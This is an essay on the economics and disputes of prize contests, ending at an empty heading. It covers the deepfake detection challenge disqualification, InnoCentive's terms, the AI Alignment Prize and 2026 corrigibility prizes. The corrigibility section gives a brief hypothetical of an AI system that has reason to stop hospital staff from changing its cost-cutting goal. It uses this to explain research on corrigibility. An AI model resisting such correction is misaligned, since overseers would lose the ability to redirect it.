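Facebook's choice of log loss, made before the contest, was itself a judgment. Dolhansky and colleagues explain that a platform searching for deepfakes cares mostly about false alarms, because perhaps fewer than one video in a million is a deepfake. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real videos would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fake it caught. They still used log loss because a measure built around false alarms gave tiny, noisy numbers, and they only needed to rank the teams. Facebook's engineers did not plan to use the winning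 program as it stood. Fortune (2020) reported that they would probably borrow ideas from it, partly because Seferbekov had to make the algorithm public and people could then learn to fool it.

### The dispute over outside data

A team called All Faces Are Real, not Seferbekov, had led when the hidden scores first came out. When Facebook announced the winners on June 12, 2020, it explained that the top two teams in the preliminary standings had trained their programs on outside data that the rules did not allow. All Faces Are Real dropped to seventh place, with a log loss of 0.4453, and won nothing. Facebook had presumably thrown out the team's leading entry and ranked the team on its other one, and some competitors called the team "semi-disqualified".

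The rules allowed outside data on two conditions, which Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) quotes. The data had to be available to all participants at no cost, and a team had to post access to it on the contest forum before the entry deadline. All Faces Are Real had trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits, and on faces the team had collected from YouTube videos. The uploaders had released those videos under a Creative Commons license that permits commercial use. The team believed it had met both conditions.

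The team said Facebook and Kaggle agreed that it had. They objected under a different part of the rules, on the documentation that winners must supply, and asked for additional permissions or licenses from the people who appeared in the outside data. The team had none and could not identify the people to ask them. It also quoted Facebook as finding that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", but it did not learn which data Facebook meant.

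Dolhansky and colleagues later gave what looks like a simpler reason, mentioning in passing in their paper that the rules did not allow YouTube data. They had pasted the logos of deepfake YouTube channels onto some genuine videos in the hidden set, to catch programs that had learned to treat such logos as a sign of fakery. But if the rules banned YouTube data outright, Facebook would not have needed to ask the team for permissions.

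Facebook had a serious reason to care about consent. It had paid 3,426 actors who agreed to let software alter their faces, because earlier datasets had used people who never agreed. A Creative Commons license covers the uploader's copyright but does not show that everyone in the video consented to this use. Facebook also wanted to publish the winning programs, and publishing one built on faces used without permission could have caused it trouble.

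The team's complaint about how Facebook enforced the rule is harder to answer. Seferbekov had asked on the forum how the organizers would check outside data, and his separate question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. Another entrant, IQT, described training on a smaller version of the same Flickr portraits that All Faces Are Real used. If Facebook wanted written consent from everyone pictured, it could have said so in the rule on outside data, where contestants would look for it.

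Disqualifying a team saved Facebook no money, because the $1 million went to contestants either way, so bad faith is an unlikely explanation. All Faces Are Real still lost first place despite having the best score. Synced notes that the rules limited any contestant's damages to $10.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize, a yearly contest that began in 2024, combines a scored track with judged awards. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, and a program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Kaggle scores the programs on hidden puzzles. A team must also release its code to win money.

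That condition decided first place in 2024. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. The condition needed no interpretation, because MindsAI knew about it and turned the money down. For 2025 the organizers required teams to release their code before receiving their official scores on the hidden puzzles, so a team could no longer see its result before deciding whether to publish.

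The 2025 contest used harder puzzles and offered $700,000 for a score of 85%. Nobody came close, and the organizers kept that money. The best team, NVARC, scored 24% and won $25,000. The top judged award, $50,000 for a paper, went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a very small neural network that improves its answer in repeated passes. The network scored under 10% on the harder puzzles, so it would have won nothing on the scored track. Judges could reward the idea, but an author who thought another paper deserved the award had no score to support that view. The 2026 contest added ARC-AGI-3, a new kind of test made up of interactive games without instructions.

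### Disputes move from quality to eligibility

A score shows which entry did best on the test, but people can still dispute whether that entry should count. Similarly, they can disagree over who found a mathematical proof even after a computer has checked it.

Contestants also raise these questions about each other. In a forum post titled *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, a competitor in a contest on DrivenData, another competition site, complained that some scores were too good to be honest. A rival team had earlier asked the competitor's team for its file of predictions to train on, and DrivenData had disqualified the rival. The competitor suspected that others were doing the same, which would not necessarily have made the scores inaccurate.

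Sponsors have less discretion over eligibility than over quality. They have to point to a rule to disqualify a team, and the money then usually goes to the next team on the list, which they did not choose. But sponsors tend to examine only the leading entries, after learning who submitted them, so a sponsor that disliked the leader could look harder for a breach. Settling eligibility before anyone sees the final scores, as the ARC Prize does with code release, removes part of that opportunity. Answering contestants' questions before the deadline would have prevented much of the trouble in the deepfake contest.

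In Facebook's next contests, a demand for permissions could no longer surprise contestants. The rules for DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*, held in 2021, required leading contestants to certify in writing that they had permission to use all their outside data, and to document it if asked. DrivenData set a similar requirement for a Meta contest in 2023. However, the 2021 rules also let Facebook disqualify a team merely because it believed the team lacked the necessary consents, even if the team had certified otherwise.

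## Online contest platforms: guaranteed prizes and protection for disclosed ideas

A company that wants a logo has to choose among the entries by judgment because it cannot score them against hidden data, so designers have to hope that it will pick a winner and pay. Contest websites need both sponsors and contestants, so they have looked for ways to reassure the contestants. Some let a sponsor hand over the prize money in advance, and others use contracts to limit what a sponsor may do with an idea it has seen but not paid for.

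### Prize guarantees on a design site

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Managing the Crowds*, studied a leading website for design contests, whose managers asked them not to name it. A sponsor describes the design it wants and announces a prize, and designers submit their work one after another until the contest closes. The winner takes the whole prize. During the contest, the sponsor can rate each design and post public comments.

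Sponsors did not have to pay anything up front. In a summary for general readers, *Getting the best out of your crowdsourcing contest*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2018) explain that some sponsors were only trying the site out and some never meant to pay. The worst rejected every design and later used the ideas. An honest sponsor could set itself apart by paying the prize to the site in advance, which guaranteed that it would pick a winner and that the winner would be paid.

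Since doubt about payment keeps contestants away, a guarantee should bring in more designs. Jian and colleagues found that it did, and they call the increase dramatic in their summary. They used matching estimators, which compare each guaranteed contest with unguaranteed contests that are similar in other recorded ways. For instance, a researcher might compare the number of designs submitted to a guaranteed $500 logo contest with the numbers submitted to unguaranteed $500 logo contests of the same length. The estimated effect is the average difference across many such comparisons.

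Feedback also attracted more submissions, and the effect was larger in contests without a guarantee, where designers had more doubt about being paid. Rating designs suggests that a sponsor is still active and cares about the result. Experienced designers on the site said that sponsors who had neither prepaid nor commented usually did not pay. Feedback is weaker evidence than prepayment, since a dishonest sponsor can also rate designs, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the trust it creates may be unfounded.

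Very high and very harsh ratings both discouraged further submissions. After a very high rating, other designers concluded that someone had already sent in the winning design, though this effect was smaller when the prize was guaranteed. Many contest sites also let a sponsor mark a design as unacceptable, which is worse than giving it one star. Jian and colleagues suggest that designers took such harsh ratings as a sign that the sponsor was too picky to pay anyone. An unguaranteed contest is a threshold prize whose threshold is known only to the sponsor, and designers can infer from a harsh rating that the threshold is high. According to the summary, harsh ratings did less damage in guaranteed contests, but the paper's abstract reports a smaller effect only for very high ratings, so the claim about harsh ones is less secure.

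### What the comparison cannot rule out

Matching adjusts only for differences that the site recorded. Sponsors chose whether to guarantee a prize, and those who did may have been more serious in other ways. They may have written clearer briefs, answered questions faster or wanted more attractive work. If so, designers would have preferred their contests even without the guarantee, and the estimated effect of the guarantee would include that preference.

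The guarantee may also have drawn designers from other contests without increasing the total number of designers. Sponsors posted hundreds of contests a day, and a designer working on a guaranteed contest has less time for the others. If every sponsor guaranteed its prize, each might gain much less than the comparison suggests.

A randomized experiment could settle the first of these doubts. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports one on Taskcn, a large Chinese contest site, but it varied the size of the reward and the presence of a strong early entry, not the guarantee. Higher rewards brought in significantly more submissions. This indirectly supports the finding on guarantees, because a prize that contestants think has a 50% chance of being paid should attract them about as well as a certain prize half the size.

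More submissions also do not necessarily mean better ones. In Taylor's model, each contestant does less work once the field is large enough. For a logo, a wide choice is probably worth having, because the sponsor may not know what it likes until it sees it. But for a research essay that takes weeks to write, a guarantee would be more useful if it persuaded a few strong researchers to enter than if it attracted many entrants.

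A guarantee also does not ensure that the right person wins. A dishonest sponsor could enter its own contest under another name and win its money back, unless the site checks who the winner is. It could also pay one designer and copy the others' work, because it sees every entry.

### Arrow's disclosure problem

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why ideas are hard to sell. A buyer does not know what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it.

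Suppose Mara has worked out why a popular method of testing AI systems will fail. She writes to the foundation and offers to explain the problem for $20,000. The foundation cannot tell whether she has found something important or something it already knows, so it asks for details. If she gives them, it can fix its tests without paying her, but if she refuses, it has no reason to think the idea is worth $20,000.

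A patent solves this for some inventions, because the inventor can show the invention to everyone and still stop them from using it. Mara cannot patent an argument. Copyright protects the words of her essay, but the foundation's researchers could put the same argument in their own words. She could ask the foundation to sign a confidentiality agreement before she explains her argument, but it may be reluctant, since its own staff might already be working on the same idea.

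She could also reveal part of the idea. Liotard's study of innovation websites, *Les plateformes d'innovation sur Internet* (2012), explains that a seller has to tell the buyer enough to judge the invention, but not so much that the buyer can imitate it. Liotard also recounts how sellers can signal quality without revealing more, by asking for a share of future sales. That share is worth little if the invention is poor, so someone with a weak invention would rather have a fixed sum. A prize normally offers only a fixed sum, so entrants cannot send this signal.

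A fixed prize solves part of Arrow's problem because the sponsor commits to a price before it sees any ideas. It then has to judge only which idea is best, not what each is worth in dollars. But this protects only the winner. The other contestants have shown the sponsor their ideas and received nothing, and if the sponsor can reject every entry, even the best contestant may be in that position.

### When the inventor can go to a rival

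In *Expropriation and Inventors* (1994), James Anton and Dennis Yao argued that even after an inventor without a patent reveals an idea to a buyer, the buyer may pay to keep the inventor from revealing it to somebody else.

Suppose an inventor finds a cheaper way to make a common drug and shows it to company A. The method is worth $100,000 to A if A alone has it. If its competitor B has it too, price competition reduces the gain to $30,000 each. A could use the method without paying, but the inventor could then take it to B and might get half of B's gain, or $15,000. That would reduce A's gain by $70,000. Both A and the inventor are therefore better off if A pays the inventor between $15,000 and $70,000 to keep the method from B.

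The payment has to depend on B not getting the method, or the inventor could take A's money and then go to B. A court can check this more easily than the quality of the idea, since it only has to find out whether B is using the method. Without the $15,000 from B, the inventor would have less reason to carry out the threat, and A may decide to risk it.

The inventor has power over A because A would be harmed if a competitor used the method. If the companies sold in different countries and each could gain the full $100,000, A would lose nothing when B learned the method and would pay nothing to prevent it. A charitable foundation is in much the same position. It wants good ideas about AI safety to spread, so Mara cannot pressure it by threatening to tell another foundation. She has more power over a company that wants to keep her idea to itself.

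### Why the best ideas may stay out of a contest

Someone with an excellent idea may do better by staying out of a contest. Ding and Wolfstetter model a sponsor that offers a fixed prize but cannot commit to ignoring people who don't enter. Even if the sponsor announces that it will consider only entries, it will bargain with an outsider who later offers something better.

In their model, two inventors each pay to make one attempt at an innovation. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and the result is worth between nothing and $160,000, with every value equally likely. Only the sponsor has any use for it. Each inventor sees only their own result and decides whether to enter it. After the contest, an inventor who stayed out can approach the sponsor. If that inventor has the better innovation, the inventor and the sponsor split the gain from the deal equally.

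Suppose the prize is $10,000. One inventor has an innovation worth $120,000 and stays out, while the other enters an innovation worth $40,000 and wins. The sponsor already has the $40,000 innovation, so the better one adds $80,000. The inventor who stayed out gets half of that, $40,000, which is four times the prize.

At this prize, inventors enter innovations worth less than $80,000 and hold back better ones. An inventor at the boundary earns $10,000 on average either way. Entering earns $10,000 for certain, because any rival with a better innovation stays out. Staying out earns nothing if the rival's innovation is better, which happens half the time, and $20,000 on average if it is worse. The entries are worth $40,000 on average, and the innovations held back are worth $120,000. One time in four, both inventors stay out and the contest receives no entries.

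The sponsor could raise the prize until inventors submitted even the best innovations, which takes $40,000 in this example. Ding and Wolfstetter also consider charging inventors a registration fee. The table applies their formulas to the example. In every row the sponsor gets the better innovation, worth about $106,700 on average, but the price it pays varies.

| Arrangement | Prize | Innovations that stay out | Average payment by the sponsor, less fees |
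|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor can commit to ignoring outsiders | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Sponsor cannot commit, low prize | $10,000 | Those worth over $80,000 | $37,500 |
| Sponsor cannot commit, high prize | $40,000 | None | $40,000 |
| Sponsor cannot commit, high prize and a fee of about $16,700 per inventor | $60,000 | None | $26,700 |

Without a fee, the sponsor does slightly better with the low prize, so it accepts a contest that attracts the weaker ideas. With a fee, it can afford a prize that brings everyone in, but only if inventors trust it enough to pay first. The problem disappears if attempts are expensive. If each cost $20,000, the sponsor would need a $40,000 prize just to attract two inventors, and that is enough to keep the best innovations in. Inventors have the most reason to stay out when their work costs little to produce but may turn out to be very valuable, as a short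 essay might.

Ding and Wolfstetter use John Wesley Hyatt as a historical example of an inventor leaving a contest. The company Phelan & Collander advertised $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, and Hyatt developed celluloid in response. Instead of claiming the prize, he patented celluloid in 1869 and licensed it for products that included film, ping-pong balls and dental plates. His situation differs somewhat from the one in the model. Hyatt had a patent and could sell to other industries, whereas the inventors in the model have no patent and no other buyers, and stay out only to get more from the same sponsor.

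The model also leaves out Arrow's problem. An inventor who stays out of the contest still has to show the innovation to the sponsor in order to bargain, and Ding and Wolfstetter assume that the sponsor then pays half the gain. If the sponsor could instead use the idea without paying, inventors would gain nothing by staying out, and any credible prize would be better. A sponsor known for bargaining fairly in private is therefore more likely to lose its best contest entries than one known for taking ideas.

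A researcher like Mara might also skip a contest because she could publish her essay, use it to get a job, or start a company around it instead. A sponsor that offers too little may get essays mainly from people who have no better use for them.

### How InnoCentive handled disclosure

InnoCentive is a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to technical problems. The drug company Eli Lilly created it in 2000, and it now belongs to Wazoku, a company that sells innovation software and services. It calls sponsors "seekers" and contestants "solvers".

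Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, examined 166 problems that 26 companies posted between June 2001 and January 2005. Most of the companies had already tried to solve the problem themselves. Prizes averaged about $30,000. For each problem, about 240 people looked at the full description and ten submitted a solution. The companies found solutions to 49 of the problems and made 75 awards, about one for every 22 submissions. How companies treated losing submissions mattered a great deal to contestants, especially because many were risking older work. More than half of the winners who answered a survey had drawn on solutions they had developed earlier.

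*Prize4Life*, a 2007 post by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that works on intellectual property, reproduces InnoCentive's agreement with contestants.

A contestant saw only a summary of the problem and had to accept the agreement, including a duty of secrecy, before reading the details. InnoCentive screened the solutions and passed suitable ones to the sponsor, whose scientists read them in full. Neither side learned who the other was.

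Submitting a solution gave the sponsor an exclusive option to buy it, lasting 90 days from the contest deadline. During that time the sponsor could review and test the solution, and the contestant could not use it or sell it to anyone else for the purpose of the contest.

If the sponsor accepted the solution, InnoCentive paid the prize and only then acquired the contestant's rights. Before the transfer, InnoCentive asked the winner's employer to give up any claim to the work, and in two cases the employer refused.

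If the sponsor did not accept the solution, the option ended and the rights stayed with the contestant. The sponsor and InnoCentive still had to keep the solution secret and could not use it. Lakhani and colleagues report that InnoCentive's contracts with sponsors let it audit the work of the sponsors' research laboratories to help enforce these duties.

Sponsors kept full discretion under this system and could reject a solution that met every published criterion. But a sponsor had to pay for any solution it wanted to use, so it could no longer get a good idea for free by calling it bad. This gave sponsors a reason to be honest about the solutions they needed, without a court having to decide whether a solution was good.

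Liotard sees the system as an answer to the usual obstacles to selling technology. The buyer can inspect the whole solution before paying, the price is fixed in advance, and an individual does not have to negotiate with a multinational company.

InnoCentive's rules also dealt with the threats that Anton and Yao, and Ding and Wolfstetter, describe. For 90 days, contestants could not take a solution to the sponsor's competitors. A contestant who did not know the sponsor's identity could not easily approach it privately for a better price. For a year after leaving InnoCentive, contestants needed its written permission to sell a sponsor anything based on the confidential problem descriptions. These rules protected the sponsor and InnoCentive's business, and took bargaining power away from contestants.

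### How strong the protection was

The promise about rejected solutions had exceptions. A sponsor could use a rejected idea if its business records showed that it already knew the idea, or that staff who had never seen the solution had come up with it independently. These exceptions are reasonable, since a company should not lose its own work because a stranger submits the same thing. But most of these companies had already worked on the problem, some for several years, and might well find something similar in their records.

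Some uses would also be hard to detect. Because of a rejected solution, a company might abandon one line of research and fund another, which would leave no trace of the contestant's method in any product. The contestant could not watch for misuse because the sponsor was anonymous. The only remaining safeguard was InnoCentive's right to audit, which Lakhani and colleagues describe without saying whether InnoCentive ever used it.

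InnoCentive had reasons both to audit sponsors and not to. Contestants would stop submitting if they heard that sponsors stole ideas. But the sponsors were its paying customers, and it was a small firm, with revenue of $3.3 million in 2010 according to Liotard. Auditing a large drug company's laboratories would have been expensive and would have upset a client. Outside evidence is also hard to get. Liotard identified ten companies that had used the site but could interview people at only three, because the companies treated the subject as confidential.

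Contestants who thought a sponsor had cheated them could do little. InnoCentive did not promise that sponsors would pay their awards, and it limited its own liability to what it had paid the contestant in the previous three months, which was nothing for someone who had never won. Contestants had one year to bring a claim. Either side could ask for arbitration, which took place in Boston, and the two sides normally split the cost.

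### What sponsors can do under Wazoku's terms

The terms now give contestants less protection, at least in some contests. A 2025 version of Wazoku's *Challenge Agreement*, for contests with cash prizes, lets contestants keep ownership of their solutions. But submitting a solution, even a losing one, gives the sponsor a permanent, free license to use it for any purpose. The license is non-exclusive, so the contestant can still sell the idea to others.

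A sponsor has to choose the winners within 75 days of the deadline, or it loses its license to every solution it has not paid for. This gives the sponsor a strong reason to decide quickly but much less reason to pay well, because a sponsor that picks one winner on time may use all the other solutions too. For example, with ten entries and a single $30,000 prize, the sponsor gets ten ideas for $3,000 each.

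The agreement does not make clear whether a sponsor can meet the deadline by announcing that nobody has won. The sponsor has sole discretion over whether to make any award, so it could argue that such an announcement on day 60 meets the deadline and lets it keep a free license to everything. A contestant could reply that a sponsor with no winners has not chosen any.

Sponsors have a fair reason to want a license to losing entries. A company that reads solutions to a problem its own scientists are working on may later be accused of stealing them. Under the old terms, it had to prove from its records that it had the idea first. The license removes that burden by allowing the company to use losing entries, which is what contestants feared.

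A sponsor that wants to own a solution outright can pay a further award, and ownership passes only when the contestant receives the money. In contests that allow this, winners must keep their solutions secret until the sponsor turns down the purchase or two years have passed since the deadline. A winner who hoped to publish might object more to the secrecy than to the license.

Wazoku also does not hold the prize money the way the design site does. It pays winners only after the sponsor has paid Wazoku, so a winner does not get paid if the sponsor never sends the money. According to Innocentive's *Solver Verification and Award Information*, Wazoku passes the money on as soon as it arrives.

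InnoCentive used to sort its contests into types, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* still describes. In "ideation" contests, which asked for ideas such as a new product line, the sponsor had to make at least one award but received a license to every entry, including the losing ones. In contests for a worked-out design or a prototype, the sponsor had to pay only if a solution met all the criteria, and the treatment of rights varied. The guaranteed award in an ideation contest was therefore partly a payment for everyone's ideas, though only winners received it.

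Under HeroX's *Challenge-Specific Agreement* for one contest, every submission became the sponsor's property and the sponsor could use all of them in advertising, but only the winner had to sign over the intellectual property. Terms can differ between contests on the same site, so contestants have to read each contest's agreement to find out what happens to losing ideas.

### A sponsor that wants the idea used

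Most of InnoCentive's sponsors wanted solutions for their own use, but Prize4Life, a charity Avichai Kremer founded after learning he had the nerve disease ALS, wanted someone to develop the solution and did not much mind who. In November 2006 it offered up to $1 million through InnoCentive for a biomarker, a biological measurement that would show how fast ALS was progressing. It also offered $15,000 each for up to five theoretical proposals, which scientists would judge on paper.

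The charity replaced InnoCentive's usual transfer of rights with a rule that gave the author of a winning proposal 24 months to turn it into a working test and keep all the rights. If the author could not or did not want to, the charity received a free license that it could pass on to another contestant. This prevented an author from winning $15,000 and then leaving the idea unused. The charity still had absolute discretion over which proposals to accept, and could reject one that met its criteria.

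Sponsors of conceptual alignment research are closer to Prize4Life than to a drug company, because they gain when other people use a good argument and do not need to own it. Some, including the sponsors of the AI Alignment Prize, have asked entrants to publish their work. This rules out secret use but leaves the author with nothing to withhold if the judges decide not to pay.

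## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 and the corrigibility prizes of 2026

Entrants in the AI Alignment Prize had to publish their ideas before the judges decided whether to pay for them. The judges could have taken advantage of this, but over four rounds in 2017 and 2018 they paid $60,000, more than the $35,000 they had planned. They then closed the prize because few people were still entering. In 2026 Max Harms, an alignment researcher, began paying for finished work without requiring its authors to enter a contest.

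### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the prize throughout. Both wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where much early alignment research appeared. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded the prize and helped run the first round.

| Round | Open | Entries | Planned total | Paid | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 – December 31, 2017 | Over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
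| 2 | January 15 – April 1, 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| 3 | April 15 – June 30, 2018 | From 12 people | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | July 15 – December 31, 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) gave the $5,000 first prize in round one to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. His post classified the ways Goodhart's law operates, the law being that a measure tends to become misleading once people aim for it. The judges thought the law was well known but the classification was new and valuable. Five other people won $2,000 each, including John Maxwell, whose philosophical ideas intrigued the judges even though they did not like his overall proposal.

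In round two, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won $5,000 for a 67-page paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. The judges praised its detail and rigor. Garrabrant came second and won $4,000 for several posts, each of which the judges considered a small step forward.

In round three, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, for an essay on her research agenda. They found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, and liked that she explained her choice of problems concretely enough for others to disagree with her. Alexander Turner, a student, won $2,500 for two posts on preventing AI systems from causing side effects. The judges especially liked the discussion the posts had started.

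The announcement for round four gave no reasons for the awards. Turner won $7,500, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared $7,500 for a series of posts. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each.

Judges can reward rigor in one round and lively discussion in the next without necessarily being inconsistent, since good alignment work can have either. But entrants who studied the earlier results could not tell which the judges would reward next.

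### Broad criteria and a minimum total

The judges asked for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment", a much broader request than that of the later contest on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it knows), which posed a single problem. Even Garrabrant, a previous winner, was unsure what the judges wanted. Garrabrant had four posts that might suit round two, and readers had voted most for the ones Garrabrant thought least important. Garrabrant asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four as one entry. Another reader didn't enter round one because they hadn't realized a blog post could qualify. In round four the judges limited each person to one entry, so authors had to choose which work to send.

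The judges were much more precise about money. From round two on, they promised to pay at least $10,000 in total and at least $5,000 for first prize. Anyone could check this prize guarantee by adding up the announced awards. The judges could still decide how much to pay above those minimums.

AI Alignment Awards, a later contest with two topics, stated a maximum instead. It offered prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000, and that only exceptional submissions would win more. It received 118 submissions and, by its own account, paid a largest prize of $16,000. The organizers broke no promise, but entrants had to guess whether any entry would count as exceptional, whereas entrants to the AI Alignment Prize could work out the least it would pay.

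### What paying extra did for credibility

The AI Alignment Prize paid more than planned in three of its four rounds. The judges announced the extra money after the work was done, so it could not have made anyone work harder in that round unless they expected it. It could only reassure people considering entering the next round.

Paying more than promised should have been quite reassuring, because a sponsor that pays only to attract future entrants has no reason to do it. Christiano seems to have had a different motive, which he explained when a reader objected to the award for Everitt and Hutter's paper because they had been writing it anyway. He wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money. Paying only for work that would not otherwise have happened would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. A sponsor who thinks this way gains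 little by calling good work bad, so the temptation to cheat that economists worry about mostly disappears.

Entrants had to infer this motive from Christiano's conduct and comments, and it would not reassure them about a different sponsor. It also left some doubt about the amount. After two payments of $15,000, an entrant might have expected a third, but round three paid exactly the minimum.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev were also deciding how to spend Christiano's money. Letina and colleagues' reasoning implies that he should have fixed the total in advance so that the judges could not be too generous, but he apparently did not mind the risk.

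### Publishing before payment

Authors gave up secrecy in return for a dated public record of who had written what. If Christiano or anyone else had used a losing idea, its author could have pointed to the post.

Publication also let authors who lost get comments on their work, and one winner wrote that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money. Other researchers could build on the entries immediately. One researcher worked with Garrabrant to turn the Goodhart post into a formal paper, then entered it in round two.

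The judges emailed private feedback on early entries. Entrants could use it to improve their work before the deadline, and it showed them that somebody was reading their entries. Because this took time, the judges warned that they might have to give less feedback if too many entries arrived.

The organizers did not publish a list of all the entries. When a reader asked for one, a judge replied that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Another reader suggested listing everything and labeling the winners. A full list would have made the judging easier to check, because outsiders could read the winning entries but could not easily tell whether a better one had lost.

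### Why the organizers stopped

After round four, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize had prompted a lot of good work, but that participation kept falling and the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. Commenters on LessWrong suggested several reasons for the decline.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev at first thought two and a half months might be too short, so they kept round four open for five and a half months. That round received ten entries, while round one had received more than 40 in under two months, so lack of time was probably not the main problem.

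Slepnev later attributed the early numbers to novelty. But round two was almost as large as round one, and it should have been much smaller if people had entered only because the prize was new. The big drop came between rounds two and three. It was somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because the round-three figure counts people and the earlier ones count entries, and one person could send several.

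The timing fits Turner's explanation better. Turner thought that about 30 people who would not normally have worked on alignment tried it, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up. Turner had felt the same way during round two, and other commenters agreed. A 67-page paper by two academics was among the round two winners, and newcomers who saw that had reason to stay away from round three. But this explanation rests on the recollections of a few commenters, and Turner, who suggested surveying the entrants, had kept entering.

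A related complaint was that the money went to people who already had funding. One commenter said that none of the winners had a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that this was wrong in at least one case. During round three, Turner was taking courses and doing research on designing molecules, and developed one of the winning ideas in five to ten spare hours a week. The second winning post took about 13 hours. Even so, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won $38,000 of the $60,000, counting the $7,500 that Garrabrant shared with Demski.

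The prize may have changed what some funded researchers did, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, who both had jobs at MIRI. Garrabrant said that the Goodhart post had been one-fifth written for months and would probably not have been finished without the prize, and that finishing it led to later posts. Kosoy said she would probably have written her essay much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything without a significant theorem. These are the winners' own accounts, but neither had much to gain by crediting the prize after winning it.

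Christiano opposed making this kind of influence a condition of winning because it would be hard to assess and would pressure every winner to make it look as if the prize had caused the work. One reader who wanted the prize to focus on new work conceded that they could not think of a rule without strange side effects.

Prize money alone cannot explain the number of entries. The prize paid an average of about $375 per entry in round one and $2,000 in round four. If people had been responding to average winnings, as in the entry model, more of them should have entered as the competition thinned. One commenter used this argument to support keeping the prize open, since the number of entries should settle somewhere above zero. Slepnev answered that people entered more for prestige than for a chance at $5,000, and that a prize with fewer entries has less prestige, so each drop would cause another.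 The last two rounds drew 12 people and then 10 entries, which could indicate either a stable level or a slower decline.

Slepnev had suggested closing the prize, and the other organizers agreed. Slepnev thought that offering ten times as much money might have helped but would mostly have attracted bad entries, and said that working on a project that did not grow was not fun. The prize paid reliably, but some entrants stopped because they thought they would lose. None of those who explained why they had stopped said they doubted that the judges would pay.

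The organizers had never promised more than one further round. A commenter argued that a year was too short for a fair test, because researchers will plan six months of work around a prize only if they are confident it will still exist when they finish. Another had missed the fourth deadline and was preparing an entry for a fifth round that never came. One commenter proposed accepting nominations, so that authors would not have to submit their own work, and paying whenever something good enough appeared. Harms's prizes resemble this proposal.

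### Corrigibility and the fund that rewards it

Harms's prizes are for research on corrigibility. In the simplest sense, an AI system is corrigible if people can correct it, interrupt it or shut it down. Carnegie Mellon University's *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a test of AI agents on ordinary computer tasks, uses the word this way.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no reason to avoid proper changes to that goal or to avoid shutdown. Most goals fail this test. If a hospital tells an AI system to cut costs, and the staff later want it to put patients' comfort first, the system has a reason to stop them because it will cut costs less if they change its goal.

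Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, make the broader proposal of building AI systems whose overriding aim is to help particular people guide, correct and control them. Such a system would obey a shutdown command, but it would also, for example, point out its own flaws without being asked.

In 2026 Harms began managing a fund for corrigibility research. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work, provided the money, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, holds it. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes. Harms would award $40,000 in prizes at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Nobody had to apply. Harms would watch the places where such research appears, and anyone could email a suggestion.

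The first prizes came before that schedule began. In July, Harms awarded $27,000 to six researchers. He said in a comment on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that this was mostly a way to learn the process and the paperwork. On September 30, Harms (2026) announced another $48,000 in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, which was $8,000 more than scheduled. About two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams shared the two sums. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for the paper on corrigible goals, which Harms considered perhaps the clearest advance of the past year. Harms hoped to award more than $60,000 in December.

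Harms wrote that the awards represented "only my single perspective" and that readers should not take the exact amounts too seriously. Harms also passed over some of the most important thinkers in the field, including Christiano, Armstrong and Dai, because with so little money Harms thought it better to reward people who were not yet well known. Armstrong and Dai had both won money in the AI Alignment Prize, whose judges did not exclude established researchers. Harms's choice addresses the complaint that prizes go to people who do not need them, but it makes a researcher's award depend partly on how well known they are.

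### What retroactive payment solves

A retroactive prize rewards work that researchers finished for their own reasons, without any promise of money, so they don't have to prepare an entry that may lose. The judge can also wait to see whether an idea holds up, which the judges of the AI Alignment Prize had little time to do because they read dozens of entries after a deadline.

Harms also used prizes because they sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants. This works only if researchers expect the prizes, and nobody expected the first payments in July. Harms therefore wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large, so that researchers aim for them every year. But those researchers would in effect be entering a judged contest with no deadline and very few rules, and they would again have to wonder whether the judge will pay.

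### What researchers still take on faith

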